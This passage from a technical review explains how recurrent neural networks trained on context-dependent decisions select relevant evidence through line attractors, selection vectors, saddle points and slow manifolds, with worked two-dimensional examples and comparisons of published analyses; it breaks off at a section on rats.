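In this selection rule, the right eigenvector r gives the direction of the lasting displacement, and the selection vector s determines its size. If r has length 1, s·b is the distance moved along the line. The supplement to *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* gives an equivalent derivation and notes that it holds for any system described by a first-order differential equation, so it is not limited to artificial networks.

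As the state relaxes, s·δ stays constant because its rate of change is s·F′δ = λ₀(s·δ) = 0. The state therefore moves at right angles to s. In a two-dimensional drawing, a path from the tip of a pulse at right angles to s meets the line attractor at the point where the state settles. In a network of N units, the states with the same value of s·δ form a flat surface of N − 1 dimensions and all settle at the same point on the line.

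Because the scaling sets s·r = 1, the selection vector s cannot be exactly perpendicular to the line, and its length is 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and r. At θ = 80°, s has length 5.8, so a push of length 1 along s moves the state 5.8 units along the line. Noise in the units is amplified in the same way, so it moves the state further along the line when the selection vector is at a larger angle to the line.

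An input's ordinary projection onto the line reliably indicates its lasting effect only if s and r coincide. The supplement illustrates this with three two-dimensional systems that all receive the pulse (1, 0.8). Their lines lie at about 6°, 39° and 84° to the pulse, so its projections onto them are 1.27, 1 and 0.14. Their selection vectors also differ, in a way that makes the lasting displacement 0.2 in all three.

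### The rule worked through in two dimensions

The simplest Jacobian with a line attractor gives every other mode the same decay rate k:

F′ = −k (I − r sᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying it by r gives zero, because s·r = 1. Multiplying it by any vector at right angles to s gives −k times that vector.

Let the line have direction r = (1, 0) in both contexts. Let the selection vector s be (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context, so that s·r = 1 in both. A motion pulse shifts the state by (1, 1) and a colour pulse by (1, −1). Each pulse has a projection of 1 onto the line in either context.

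In the motion context, r sᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so F′ has rows (0, k) and (0, −k). The displacement obeys

dδ₁/dt = kδ₂  and  dδ₂/dt = −kδ₂.

In the colour context, r sᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), so F′ has rows (0, −k) and (0, −k), and

dδ₁/dt = −kδ₂  and  dδ₂/dt = −kδ₂.

The two systems differ only in one sign. After a motion pulse, δ₂ decays as e^(−kt) in both. δ₁ rises from 1 towards 2 as 2 − e^(−kt) in the motion context and falls from 1 towards 0 as e^(−kt) in the colour context. With k = 0.1 per millisecond, the state moves as follows.

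| Time after the motion pulse | Motion context | Colour context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 5 ms | (1.39, 0.61) | (0.61, 0.61) |
| 10 ms | (1.63, 0.37) | (0.37, 0.37) |
| 20 ms | (1.86, 0.14) | (0.14, 0.14) |
| 30 ms | (1.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| Final | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

A colour pulse has the opposite effect. The state relaxes to (0, 0) in the motion context, where s·b = 1 − 1 = 0, and to (2, 0) in the colour context, where s·b = 1 + 1 = 2. The relaxation therefore doubles the movement along the line caused by the relevant pulse and cancels the movement caused by the irrelevant one.

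In both contexts, the eigenvalues are 0 and −k and the slow right eigenvector is (1, 0), so these alone cannot distinguish the contexts. The contexts differ in the direction of fast decay, which is (1, −1) in the motion context and (1, 1) in the colour context. In each case the irrelevant input lies along this direction, so an irrelevant pulse excites only the decaying mode.

The requirements are easy to meet with more units. The selection vector must satisfy s·r = 1, have a dot product of zero with the irrelevant input and a suitable dot product with the relevant one. These are three linear conditions on N numbers, and each further input adds one more, which helps to explain why Mante and colleagues describe the mechanism as readily scalable to large numbers of inputs. However, if the irrelevant input pointed exactly along the line, its dot product with s could not be zero, so changing the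 selection vector could not remove its effect.

### How a cue turns the selection vector

The weights are the same in both contexts, so the selection vector can change direction only because the cue changes the units' sensitivities, which scale the columns of the weight matrix J in the Jacobian.

A network of four units can show the effect. Let every entry of J be ½. Suppose the motion cue leaves units 1 and 2 with sensitivity 1 and drives units 3 and 4 so close to their ceiling that their sensitivity is 0. The colour cue does the opposite. (Real tanh units only approach these extremes.) The Jacobian is −(I − r sᵀ) in both contexts, with r = (½, ½, ½, ½). The selection vector s is (1, 1, 0, 0) in the motion context and (0, 0, 1, 1) in the colour context.

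Let the motion input be (1, 1, 1, −1) and the colour input (1, −1, 1, 1). Both have a projection of 1 onto r. The dot product of the motion input with the selection vector is 2 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context, and these values are swapped for the colour input. The selection is the same as in the two-dimensional example, with fixed weights and inputs.

The description depends on the variables the analyst chooses. When the same four-unit network is linearised in firing rates instead of activations, the selection vector stays at (1, 1, 1, 1) and the effective motion input changes from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, −1). This would count as input modulation, the alternative to selection-vector modulation in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*.

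### The pulse experiment

The selection rule is exact for a linear system, but a trained network is nonlinear. Mante and colleagues therefore tested whether the rule also described their full network. They started the network at one of its fixed points in a given context, applied a 1 ms pulse of either motion or colour, and let the network relax with the evidence inputs off. They repeated this from the other fixed points and averaged the results for each combination of input and context. For comparison, they computed the relaxation predicted by the linear approximation around the same points.

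They plotted the responses in the plane that contains the direction of the pulse and the local direction of the line. Motion and colour pulses both had substantial projections onto the line, but these projections did not predict how much of each pulse the network kept. A motion pulse, for example, had a similar initial projection in both contexts, but the state then moved further along the line in the motion context and most of the way back in the colour context. Colour pulses showed the opposite pattern. The linear approximation closely matched the full network in all four combinations of pulse and context.

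The match matters because the mathematics guarantees it only for very small displacements. A larger pulse could have pushed the state into a region where the units had different sensitivities, and the state could then have relaxed along a different path and ended somewhere else on the line. Averaging could hide a few fixed points where the approximation was poor, but Mante and colleagues also compared the eigenvectors from point to point. Within each context, the directions of r and s were remarkably consistent, and s was always aligned with the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one. The experiment leaves open whether the match holds during a full stimulus, when continuous input keeps the state away from the line for hundreds of milliseconds.

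*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) provides some support without linearising around fixed points. It tracks how the network's state shifts when one of its inputs changes slightly. On the context-dependent task, the shifts caused by the two inputs were at first both partly aligned with the leading right singular vector of the weight matrix, the direction to which the recurrent connections respond most strongly. Over time, the alignment grew for the relevant input and shrank for the irrelevant one. This singular vector differs from Mante and colleagues' selection vector, so the result supports the general idea of context-dependent alignment more than it supports the exact rule.

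### From single pulses to a running total

A stimulus is in effect a long series of pulses. If an input arrives with strength u(t) along the direction b, the position along the line, y = s·δ, obeys

dy/dt = λ₀ y + (s·b) u(t).

When λ₀ is zero, y is s·b times the sum of the evidence so far. An input with s·b = 0 adds nothing to y, however strong or prolonged it is.

The part of a steady input that the line does not store pushes the state off the line until the decay back toward it balances the push. With the Jacobian −k(I − r sᵀ), the offset settles at (b − r(s·b))u/k, which is proportional to the strength of the input. The distance from the line in Mante and colleagues' network was also proportional to input strength.

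In the earlier two-dimensional example, with k = 1, a stimulus lasting 75 time units has a motion strength of +0.02 and a colour strength of −0.1, so colour is five times as strong and favours the opposite choice. In the motion context, the state is at about (2.88, 0.12) when the stimulus ends, and it relaxes to (3, 0). In the colour context, the same stimulus brings it to about (−14.88, 0.12), and it relaxes to (−15, 0). The state moves in opposite directions along the line in the two contexts, but the second coordinate is 0.12 in both, so an observer who measured only the sideways displacement would find each input equally present whether or not it was relevant.

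A nonlinear network sums evidence evenly only if the selection vector s changes little from one fixed point to the next. If s changed direction or length along the line, the same evidence would count for more at some stages of the decision than at others, even if the selection rule held at every fixed point. Mante and colleagues found that s was consistent along the line, and this consistency is part of the explanation of how their network accumulates evidence.

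### Saddle points amplify small differences

The same expansion in eigenvectors applies at a saddle point, except that λ₀ is positive. A pulse b then leaves a displacement r(s·b)e^(λ₀t), which grows until the linear approximation fails and the state approaches one of the attractors. The selection vector s still determines how much an input counts. Close to the saddle, the boundary between the choices is the set of states where s·δ = 0.

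In Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example, the saddle at the origin has a selection vector proportional to (1.37, 1). The state (0.1, −0.13) lies just on the positive side of the boundary and ends at the attractor (1, ½), while (0.1, −0.14) lies just on the negative side and ends at (−1, −½). The two states start only 0.01 apart, but the growing mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.37, multiplies the difference between them by about 240 in 15 time units.

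*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) uses two small decision models that allow a direct comparison. One is a bistable well,

dx₁/dt = −0.6x₁³ + 2x₁ + c  and  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + c,

where c is the coherence. At c = 0, it has a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and −1, and attractors at x₁ ≈ ±1.83, where the eigenvalues are −4 and −1. The other is a linear system with eigenvalues 0 and about −1.21, and therefore a perfect line attractor.

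In the bistable well, weak evidence works by moving the saddle. At c = 0.1, the saddle sits at x₁ ≈ −0.05, so a state that starts at x₁ = 0 is already on its positive side, moves away at an increasing rate and settles near x₁ = 1.85. If the evidence switches to −0.1 when the state has reached x₁ = 1, the velocity is still positive (−0.6 + 2 − 0.1 = 1.3), and the state continues to the same choice. The evidence would have to fall below about −1.4 to remove the positive attractor and force a reversal. On the line attractor, by contrast, evidence of −0.1 cancels evidence of +0.1 of equal duration, and the state returns to where it began.

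Near a saddle, evidence that arrives at time t has a weight proportional to e^(λ₀(T − t)) at a later time T. With λ₀ = 2, evidence counts about 7.4 times as much as evidence arriving one time unit later. Early noise receives the same extra weight, so a saddle makes poor use of a long, noisy stimulus. Once the state reaches an attractor, it still encodes which option won but no longer how much evidence supported it. A network with a saddle can still select evidence by context, and Mante and colleagues found the same selection rule in a trained network that had one.

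### Telling the two apart

A positive eigenvalue suggests a saddle point, and an eigenvalue near zero suggests a line attractor. Whether λ₀ counts as near zero depends on its product with the trial length. The table shows what happens to evidence from the start of a stimulus that lasts 75 unit decay times, or 750 ms if a unit's decay time is 10 ms.

| Slowest eigenvalue λ₀ | Early evidence multiplied by | Behaviour during the stimulus |
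|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.02 | late evidence dominates |
| −0.001 | 0.93 | nearly a running total |
| 0 | 1 | a running total |
| +0.001 | 1.08 | nearly a running total |
| +0.01 | 2.1 | early evidence counts about double |
| +0.05 | 43 | early evidence decides the choice |

These values assume that the state stays where the linear approximation holds. In a network with an eigenvalue of +0.05, the state would probably reach an attractor well before a stimulus with strong evidence ends.

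A line with an attractor at each end cannot be neutral along its whole length. Near each end, the state drifts towards that end, so the drift must change direction somewhere between them. It changes direction either at a fixed point that repels states along the line or across a stretch with no drift. An approximate line attractor may therefore contain a saddle, perhaps a very weak one. A network with an approximate line attractor and a network with a saddle can both have two attractors with an unstable point between them, and differ only in how fast the state leaves the middle.

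The eigenvalues at one fixed point are not enough to identify a line attractor, because an isolated point can also have an eigenvalue of zero, for example where a saddle and an attractor merge. The evidence for a line is a series of many fixed or slow points, each with one near-zero eigenvalue and a slow eigenvector that leads to the next point. In Mante and colleagues' saddle network, the slow points lay only close to the saddle.

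The same pattern appears in networks that update in discrete steps, where the eigenvalue to look for is 1. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes networks of gated recurrent units trained on a toy task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The slow points formed a one-dimensional curve, and each had a single mode with an eigenvalue very close to 1.

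## Checking whether the line attractor describes the full network

A line attractor requires an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every point along it. Almost any change to the weights moves that eigenvalue away from zero, so a trained network can have only an approximate line attractor. The selection rule explains the network's choices only if the approximation holds along the network's trajectories in real trials and for as long as a trial lasts. Both conditions need to be checked against the full nonlinear network.

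### How a line of fixed points breaks up

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the fragility with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)  and  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁).

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and nonnegative activations is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line and −2 across it.

If the inhibition has strength w instead of 1, the only fixed point with both units active is x₁ = x₂ = 1/(1 + w), and the eigenvalue there along the old line is w − 1. At w = 0.99 the eigenvalue is −0.01, so the point is stable and every state on the line drifts to the middle. At w = 1.01 it is +0.01, so the middle is a saddle and states drift away from it to stable points at the two ends. A 1% change in two weights therefore replaces the line of fixed points with either one fixed point or three. If the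 inhibition stays at 1 but the constant drive to unit 1 rises to 1.01, no fixed point remains between the ends, and every state drifts to the end where unit 1 is active.

The drift is slow, though. Over a 750 ms stimulus, with a unit decay time of 10 ms, a displacement from the middle roughly halves at w = 0.99 and doubles at w = 1.01. At w = 0.999, the network would work almost as well as one with a perfect line attractor.

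A one-dimensional example separates the fixed points from the drift between them. Let y be the position along a line from −1 to 1, with

dy/dt = −k y(y² − ¼)(y² − 1).

At k = 0, every point on the line is a fixed point. For any positive k, only five remain, of which −1, 0 and 1 are stable and −½ and ½ are unstable. The top speed between them is about 0.11k. At k = 0.01, a state can move at most 0.085 in 75 decay times, about 4% of the length of the line. At k = 0.1, the limit is ten times higher, and the five points start to affect the state within a single trial. Because the fixed points are the same in both cases, judging whether the line is good enough for the task requires measuring how far the state drifts during a trial. In a decision network, this drift should be small compared with the movement produced by the weakest evidence the network has to use.

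Ságodi and colleagues explain why something like the line survives. Suppose that activity falls onto a line, ring or sheet of fixed points much faster than it moves along it. The persistent manifold theorem then guarantees that a sufficiently small change to the dynamics leaves a similar line, ring or sheet, called a slow manifold, close to the original. It still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it, except possibly at its edges. The drift after a time t, averaged over all starting positions, is at most t times the top speed on the manifold. Conversely, they prove that if the top speed is η, changing the velocities by at most η is enough to restore a continuum of fixed points. The top speed therefore measures how far the network is from this ideal.

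### A plane of slow points

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of its last two input pulses. Each pulse lasted 1 s and had a random value between −1 and 1, and the interval between pulses was 5 to 30 s. The network needed to hold two numbers at once, and training produced a plane of slow points rather than the plane of fixed points an engineer might use. At these slow points, two modes had eigenvalues near zero and the other 98 decayed quickly.

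Only two points on the plane counted as fixed. One attracted states along both directions on the plane, while the other attracted them along one direction and repelled them along the other. Sussillo and Barak ran the network from many slow points for 1,000 s to make the drift between the two fixed points visible. A normal trial with a new pulse took about 30 s, and states on the plane barely moved in that time.

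They then tested whether linear approximations around the slow points could replace the full network. They collected 2,000 slow points and, at each time step, updated the state using the linear approximation around the nearest one, including the nonzero velocity at that point. The full network ran during the 1 s pulse, and then the full network and the linear version each ran for 20 s from the same state, so the linear version did not have to reproduce the response during the pulse.

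After each pulse, the network has to store the new value as the latest input and move the previous value into the memory for the input before that. The mean squared difference between the patchwork and the full network was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one. Values spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance of ⅓, so these errors are about 2% and 22% of the variance. The patchwork was only roughly right for the second operation. Small errors in each linear approximation may add up when the state crosses many of them.

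### How much change the dynamics tolerate

Sussillo and Barak also added random noise to the recurrent weights of the moving-average network. They made 50 altered copies at each of several noise levels and ran each copy on 1,000 random examples. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.006, the mean squared error of the output stayed below 0.01, or about 6% of the variance of the correct answer, though the output drifted more than before. When they repeated the search for slow points in an altered network, they still found the plane in about the same place, but the network's state moved faster at every point on it, and one fixed point had become detached from it.

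Ságodi and colleagues found the same kind of damage in networks that store an angle on a ring. In a designed six-unit model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, random weight changes broke the ring of fixed points into between 2 and 12 separate points. They also trained networks of 64, 128 and 256 units, with several architectures, to remember an angle or update it from a velocity signal. All the solutions had a slow ring, usually with alternating stable points and saddles on it. Occasionally, the state instead circled the ring slowly without stopping.

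On the velocity task, errors after 256 time steps, the length of the training trials, stayed within the limit set by the top speed. Some networks with similar errors at that point had very different errors later. A state can settle close to where it started if the ring has many stable points, but it may have to travel far if the ring has few. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) describes the same difference between short and long times in networks tested for up to 2,048 steps. Good performance at the trained duration is therefore evidence of slow drift, but it is only weak evidence of which fixed points lie on the manifold.

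A network can drift slowly and still be sensitive to changes in its weights. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports on networks trained with wiring taken from the fly's heading circuit. Their slowest modes had typical discrete eigenvalues between 0.998 and 1.014, where 1 would preserve a displacement exactly. Over 100 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.998 would shrink a displacement to 82% of its size, and one of 1.014 would quadruple it. The networks were sensitive to 1% changes in their weights, as were pilot networks with shuffled wiring, which stored the heading on a deformed loop. The paper suggests that a realistic circuit model may need training specifically for robustness. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the network state during training, which favours strong attraction to the ring and may explain part of the difference.

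The theory gives four conditions for a network to lie near a continuous attractor. The network's states must correspond smoothly and almost one to one with the stored values, those values must drift at a limited speed, and the memory must withstand noise in the state and in the dynamics. A network that accumulates evidence can meet the first condition only along the middle of its line attractor, because trials with different amounts of evidence converge on the same choice point at each end. The theory therefore applies best to the period before the network commits to a choice.

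### Spectral submanifolds

Each linear approximation is accurate only near its own point, so a patchwork needs many of them. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2026) uses a single curved description instead. Its coauthors include Valerio Mante, who was first author on the original study of the context task.

The straight line along an eigenvector, on which a state stays in a linear system, usually becomes a curve in a nonlinear one. The curve touches the line at the fixed point. For example,

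dx/dt = −0.3x  and  dz/dt = −z + x²

has a fixed point at the origin, with a slow mode along x and a faster one along z. Suppose that states on the curve z = cx² never leave it. Along the curve, z changes at a rate of 2cx times dx/dt, which is −0.6cx². The second equation gives (1 − c)x² for the same rate, and the two agree when c = 2.5. States therefore fall towards the curve z = 2.5x² and approach the origin along it, while the linear approximation puts the slow motion on the line z = 0. Once a state is on the curve, x determines z, so the equation for x is enough to predict both.

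States that start on certain other curves through the origin, such as z = 2.5x² + |x|^(10/3), also stay on them, but the fourth derivative of these curves is infinite at the origin. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest curve or surface of this kind, which in the example is the parabola. The theory requires that the eigenvalues not satisfy certain whole-number relations. For example, if the slow eigenvalue were −0.5, twice its value would equal the fast eigenvalue of −1, and the calculation would have no solution for c.

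The same idea applies to a fixed point with one growing mode, where the submanifold is the curve along which states leave. This curve can reach other fixed points, well outside the region where the linear approximation holds. This is the method's main advantage for studying decisions, because a single linear system cannot contain two separate attractors and the saddle between them.

### A one-dimensional model of the context network

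Marraffa and colleagues analysed a 100-unit tanh network trained on the context-dependent task. They removed the noise, held the cue and evidence constant, found a fixed point, and fitted a curve through it to simulated trajectories. They then fitted the velocity along that curve as a polynomial in the position η:

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵.

With evidence on, the curve connects an unstable fixed point to two stable ones, one for each choice. The unstable point divides their basins, the sets of starting states that lead to each choice. Relative to the size of the trajectories, the average distance between test trajectories and the curve was about 0.007, and the reduced model's average prediction error was about 0.03. The model's single equation therefore closely reproduced the activity of the network's 100 units once the fast modes had died away.

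With evidence off, the network has a stable fixed point near the origin, where trials begin, and a slow curve attached to that point. Both errors were about 0.05. Marraffa and colleagues argue that the slow points in the line attractor account lie on this curve. States near the curve seem to rest anywhere along it because they approach the stable point so slowly. An earlier version of the work, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, adds that the two choice points also exist with evidence off, but that trajectories starting near zero do not reach their basins before the stimulus.

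The stable point near the origin may result from the training target, which required the network to keep its output constant before the evidence began. Settling at a fixed point is a simple way to do that. A network trained only on its final answer might have a different arrangement of fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues report one network for this task, so the existence of a slow curve is probably more general than the exact number of points on it.

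They varied the relevant input from −0.15 to 0.15, holding the irrelevant one at 0.036, to see how the arrangement changes with evidence. The two choice points stayed in place, but four saddle-node bifurcations occurred between about −0.015 and 0.020. As the relevant input increased, two of these bifurcations each created a stable point and an unstable one, and the other two each removed such a pair.

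The five-point equation from earlier gives a simplified picture of this process. If a constant input v is added to its right-hand side and rises above about 0.044k, the stable point in the middle merges with the unstable point on its positive side and both disappear. The unstable point on the negative side remains as the boundary between the choices, so a state that starts at zero moves to the positive choice. A negative v has the opposite effect. The equation exchanges one boundary for the other through only two bifurcations, while the trained network goes through four.

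The slow curve persists through these changes, although some of its fixed points disappear. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* shows this by comparing eigenvalues at the fixed points, where attraction towards the curve remains faster than contraction along it. The weakest evidence used in training, ±0.009, lies within the range where the bifurcations occur, so the simple arrangement of one boundary between two choices is least certain on the hardest trials.

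### How far the two accounts conflict

Marraffa and colleagues present their model as an alternative to the line attractor interpretation. They projected the input onto the slow curve and found that the projected input can point towards the wrong choice, for example with positive evidence in context 2. The network still chooses correctly because the input moves the unstable point and leaves the starting state in the correct basin. They also found the curve keeps nearly the same direction in both contexts, so it does not turn to align with the relevant input.

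Neither finding by itself contradicts the selection rule. In Mante and colleagues' network, the line also kept nearly the same direction while the selection vector s turned. An input's ordinary projection onto the line can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the line points along r = (1, 0), with s = (1, 1) and an input pulse b = (−0.5, 1). The projection of b onto the line is −0.5, but s·b is +0.5, so the state first jumps in the negative direction and then settles on the positive side of its starting point.

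Marraffa and colleagues measure position along the curve by ordinary projection, and their arrows probably show the input the same way. If the arrows show s·b instead, there is a real conflict. Calculating s·b at their fixed points would settle this.

A constant input can be described equally well as pushing the state or as moving the boundary. The running total y follows dy/dt = λ₀ y + (s·b) u, so its velocity is zero at y = −(s·b)u/λ₀. Near an unstable fixed point, this zero-velocity point is the boundary. Because λ₀ is positive there, an input that pushes the state one way moves the boundary the other way, as in the bistable well. An irrelevant input with s·b = 0 does not move the boundary.

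The reduced models behave as this equation predicts. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, varying the irrelevant input between −0.036 and 0.036 had little effect on the flow along the curve. The paper also changed the cue gradually from one context to the other while the two kinds of evidence favoured opposite choices. The boundary moved, and states that started near zero switched choice when the cue was halfway between the contexts.

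The accounts differ more in what they predict after a brief pulse. On a perfect line, the state keeps its new position until more evidence arrives. On the slow curve, it eventually returns to the stable point near the origin, unless the pulse was large enough to move it into a choice's basin of attraction. This difference matters only if the return is fast enough to affect the trial. Mante and colleagues' pulse experiment tested how the state relaxes back to the line, which depends mostly on the fast modes. The one-dimensional model describes the state only after those modes have decayed, so it leaves out much of the process that the selection vector explains.

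Both descriptions are harder to apply to noisy evidence. The basins are defined for a network with constant input, but the evidence in the original task changes at every time step. Marraffa and colleagues treat the mean of the evidence as the constant input and the noise as a small, bounded disturbance. The earlier version works this out only for the period before the evidence arrives, with noise added to the units themselves.

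When evidence is weak, its momentary value may repeatedly cross the range in which the fixed points appear and disappear, too quickly for the state to settle at any of them. If the velocity along the curve depends almost linearly on the input, the state then follows the running sum of s·b times the evidence, plus a slow drift, which is close to the line attractor account. When evidence is strong and steady, the drift towards a choice point dominates, and the basins predict the outcome better than the line attractor does.

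Marraffa and colleagues also object that linear approximations are not valid around slow points. They are right that such an approximation does not identify a curve on which states remain, and that its eigenvectors cannot predict where a state will end up. It can still predict movement over a short time if it includes the leftover velocity, although these predictions had mixed accuracy in the moving-average network. The selection rule is therefore best suited to predicting the immediate effect of an input, while the one-dimensional model is best suited to describing the full course of a decision, including the point at which contrary evidence can no longer reverse it.

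### Which weights the dynamics depend on

Whether a description holds for the full network also depends on which parts of the weight matrix the network uses. *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (Krause, Cook and colleagues, 2022) studied 20 networks of 100 units each, trained on the context task. One common way to simplify a weight matrix is to keep the directions that account for most of the variation in its entries. In an example network, 88 of these directions were necessary for good performance, defined as an error no more than four times that of the full network.

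Adding a direction could also make performance worse. One reduced network got two conditions right with 60 directions, but with 61 it ended trials at choice 2 when they should have ended at choice 1. The recurrent dynamics differed substantially only in the region where trials begin, and the dynamics elsewhere could not correct the mistake. A description that fits most of state space can therefore predict the wrong choice if it is inaccurate where trials begin.

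Krause and colleagues instead looked for operative dimensions, the directions whose removal most changes the network's movement. Removing the direction of a unit vector a changes the recurrent weights from J to J − a(aᵀJ). In a state x, the recurrent drive J h(x) loses its component along a, so the velocity changes by |a·J h(x)|. This change is largest when a points along the drive and zero when a is perpendicular to it, so each sampled state contributes one direction. Krause and colleagues combined the directions from more than 100 states along the networks' average trajectories, giving more weight to those with larger effects.

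On average, 15 of the combined dimensions were enough for good performance. The rows of the matrix determine which patterns of activity the weights respond to, and a similar analysis of them required 27 dimensions. Dimensions calculated from random states worked much less well. Dimensions from one context worked poorly in the other, but those from one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. This is consistent with each context having a slow curve that serves both choices.

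The method preserves the drive at the states the analyst selects, so a reduced network might still respond incorrectly when an input pushes it to other states. Krause and colleagues found that the first few dimensions also preserve the main features of the local linear dynamics, which reduces this concern. They caution that average trajectories may pass through regions that no single trial visits.

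To first order, a weight change ΔJ alters the speed along the line by s·(ΔJ h(x)), where s is the selection vector. A large weight change has little effect on the drift if this term is close to zero all along the line, while a small change that adds input along s can make the network lose the accumulated evidence. Random weight noise combines both kinds of change, so a network that tolerates it may still be vulnerable to a targeted change.

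### A checklist of tests

An analyst who has found what looks like a line attractor can test it as follows.

1. Start the full network from many points along the line, with the cue on and the evidence off. Let it run for the length of a stimulus and delay, and compare the drift with the movement produced by the weakest evidence.
2. Calculate the two slowest eigenvalues along the whole line. The slowest mode should last longer than a trial, and the next should decay much sooner.
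3. Apply pulses of increasing size in both contexts and find the size at which the selection rule stops predicting where the state settles. Compare it with the distance the state moves off the line during a normal stimulus.
4. Hold the evidence constant at each level used in training, including the weakest, and record which fixed points appear, move or vanish.
5. Find the boundary between the two choices and start the network just on either side of it. Eisenmann and colleagues calculated such a boundary for a 15-unit network trained on a simple two-choice task.
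6. Use the reduced model to predict individual choices on new trials with noisy evidence. Count the errors at each coherence separately, because strong evidence can hide a poor description of the difficult trials.
7. Change the weights at random and in directions chosen to alter s·(ΔJ h(x)), then measure the drift and the choices again.
8. Make the stimulus and delay longer than they were in training. A perfect line would keep adding evidence, while an approximate one will show where its fixed points pull the state.

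## Distinguishing the ways a network can ignore irrelevant evidence

By the selection rule, an irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect if the dot product of the selection vector and the displacement the pulse causes is zero. Mante and colleagues attributed the zero to a change in the selection vector, but a change in the displacement would also produce it. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues set out the possible combinations of the two changes and looked for them in rats.

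### Three ways to change a dot product

Let i₁ be the displacement caused by a pulse of motion evidence when motion is relevant, and i₂ the displacement caused by the same pulse when motion is irrelevant. Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection vectors in those two contexts. In a network that solves the task, s₁·i₁ must be larger than s₂·i₂.

Write s̄ and ī for the averages over the two contexts, and Δs and Δi for the differences, relevant minus irrelevant. Then s₁ = s̄ + ½Δs and s₂ = s̄ − ½Δs, and the same holds for i. The terms s̄·ī and ¼Δs·Δi appear in both dot products and cancel, leaving

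s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

The term s̄·Δi is input modulation and the term Δs·ī is selection-vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues also split Δi into a part along the line attractor, which gives direct input modulation, and a part at right angles to it, which gives indirect input modulation. Because s·r = 1 in both contexts, where r is the direction of the line, the direct term is r·Δi, the change in the input's ordinary projection onto the line. The indirect term depends on the recurrent dynamics to turn displacement away from the line into movement along it. The split assumes that the line points the same way in both contexts, and a fourth term appears if it doesn't.

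In two dimensions, with the line along (1, 0), each mechanism can produce the same behaviour by itself.

| Mechanism | s, relevant | s, irrelevant | i, relevant | i, irrelevant | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 and 0 |
| Selection-vector modulation | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |

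A network can also mix these mechanisms. Suppose something upstream blocks irrelevant evidence, so i₂ = (0, 0), while i₁ = (1, 1) and s = (1, 1) in both contexts. Then Δi = (1, 1), which contributes 1 along the line and 1 across it. Blocking evidence upstream is therefore a form of input modulation, and the direction of the input determines how much of it is direct.

Pagan and colleagues plot the three contributions, as percentages of the total, as a point in a triangle with one pure mechanism at each corner. Contributions can also be negative. With s₁ = (1, 1), i₁ = (1.5, 0.5), s₂ = (1, 0.5) and i₂ = (0.5, −1), the lasting effects are again 2 and 0, but the direct, indirect and selection-vector contributions are 1, 1.125 and −0.125, so this network would lie slightly outside the triangle.

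The percentages depend on whether the analyst linearises the network in activations or firing rates. Mante and colleagues used activations. Evidence enters each unit's activation through a fixed weight, so Δi is always zero and selection-vector modulation is the only possible answer. In firing rates, the cue can also change the effective input (a unit's input weight multiplied by its sensitivity), as in the earlier four-unit example. Pagan and colleagues used firing rates, which are also what electrodes measure.

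### What happens just after a pulse

The three mechanisms differ in how quickly context affects the response to a pulse. If all the fast modes decay at the same rate k, a pulse first puts the state at r·i along the line, and the state then relaxes to s·i. With direct input modulation, the response to the relevant pulse in the table is 2 from the start, the response to the irrelevant pulse is 0, and neither changes afterward. With either of the other mechanisms, both responses start at 1, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The relevant one then rises to 2 and the irrelevant one falls to 0, so the gap between contexts is 2(1 − e^(−kt)).

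| Time after the pulse, with 1/k = 100 ms | Gap, direct | Gap, indirect or selection-vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 2 | 0 |
| 50 ms | 2 | 0.79 |
| 100 ms | 2 | 1.26 |
| 300 ms | 2 | 1.90 |

Position along the line therefore distinguishes direct input modulation from the other two mechanisms, but it cannot distinguish those two from each other. The sideways displacement can distinguish them if it is measured before the recurrent dynamics have had time to act. In the example, the displacement starts at +1 in one context and −1 in the other under indirect input modulation, and at +1 in both contexts under selection-vector modulation.

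Setting the network's state directly would give a cleaner test. Pushing the state by (0, 1) in both contexts has lasting effects of 0 and 0 in the direct example, 1 and 1 in the indirect example, and 1 and −1 in the selection-vector example. The push bypasses the normal inputs, so its effect can differ between contexts only if the selection vector changes.

Because the gap grows gradually, context should affect the weight of late pulses on the animal's choice less than that of early ones. If the animal commits to a choice at time T, a pulse at time t has had only T − t to develop its contextual difference. With a time constant of 100 ms, a pulse 50 ms before the commitment has reached 39% of the full difference, and one 300 ms before has reached 95%. Under direct input modulation, context should affect the weight of all pulses equally.

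### Rats listening to pulses

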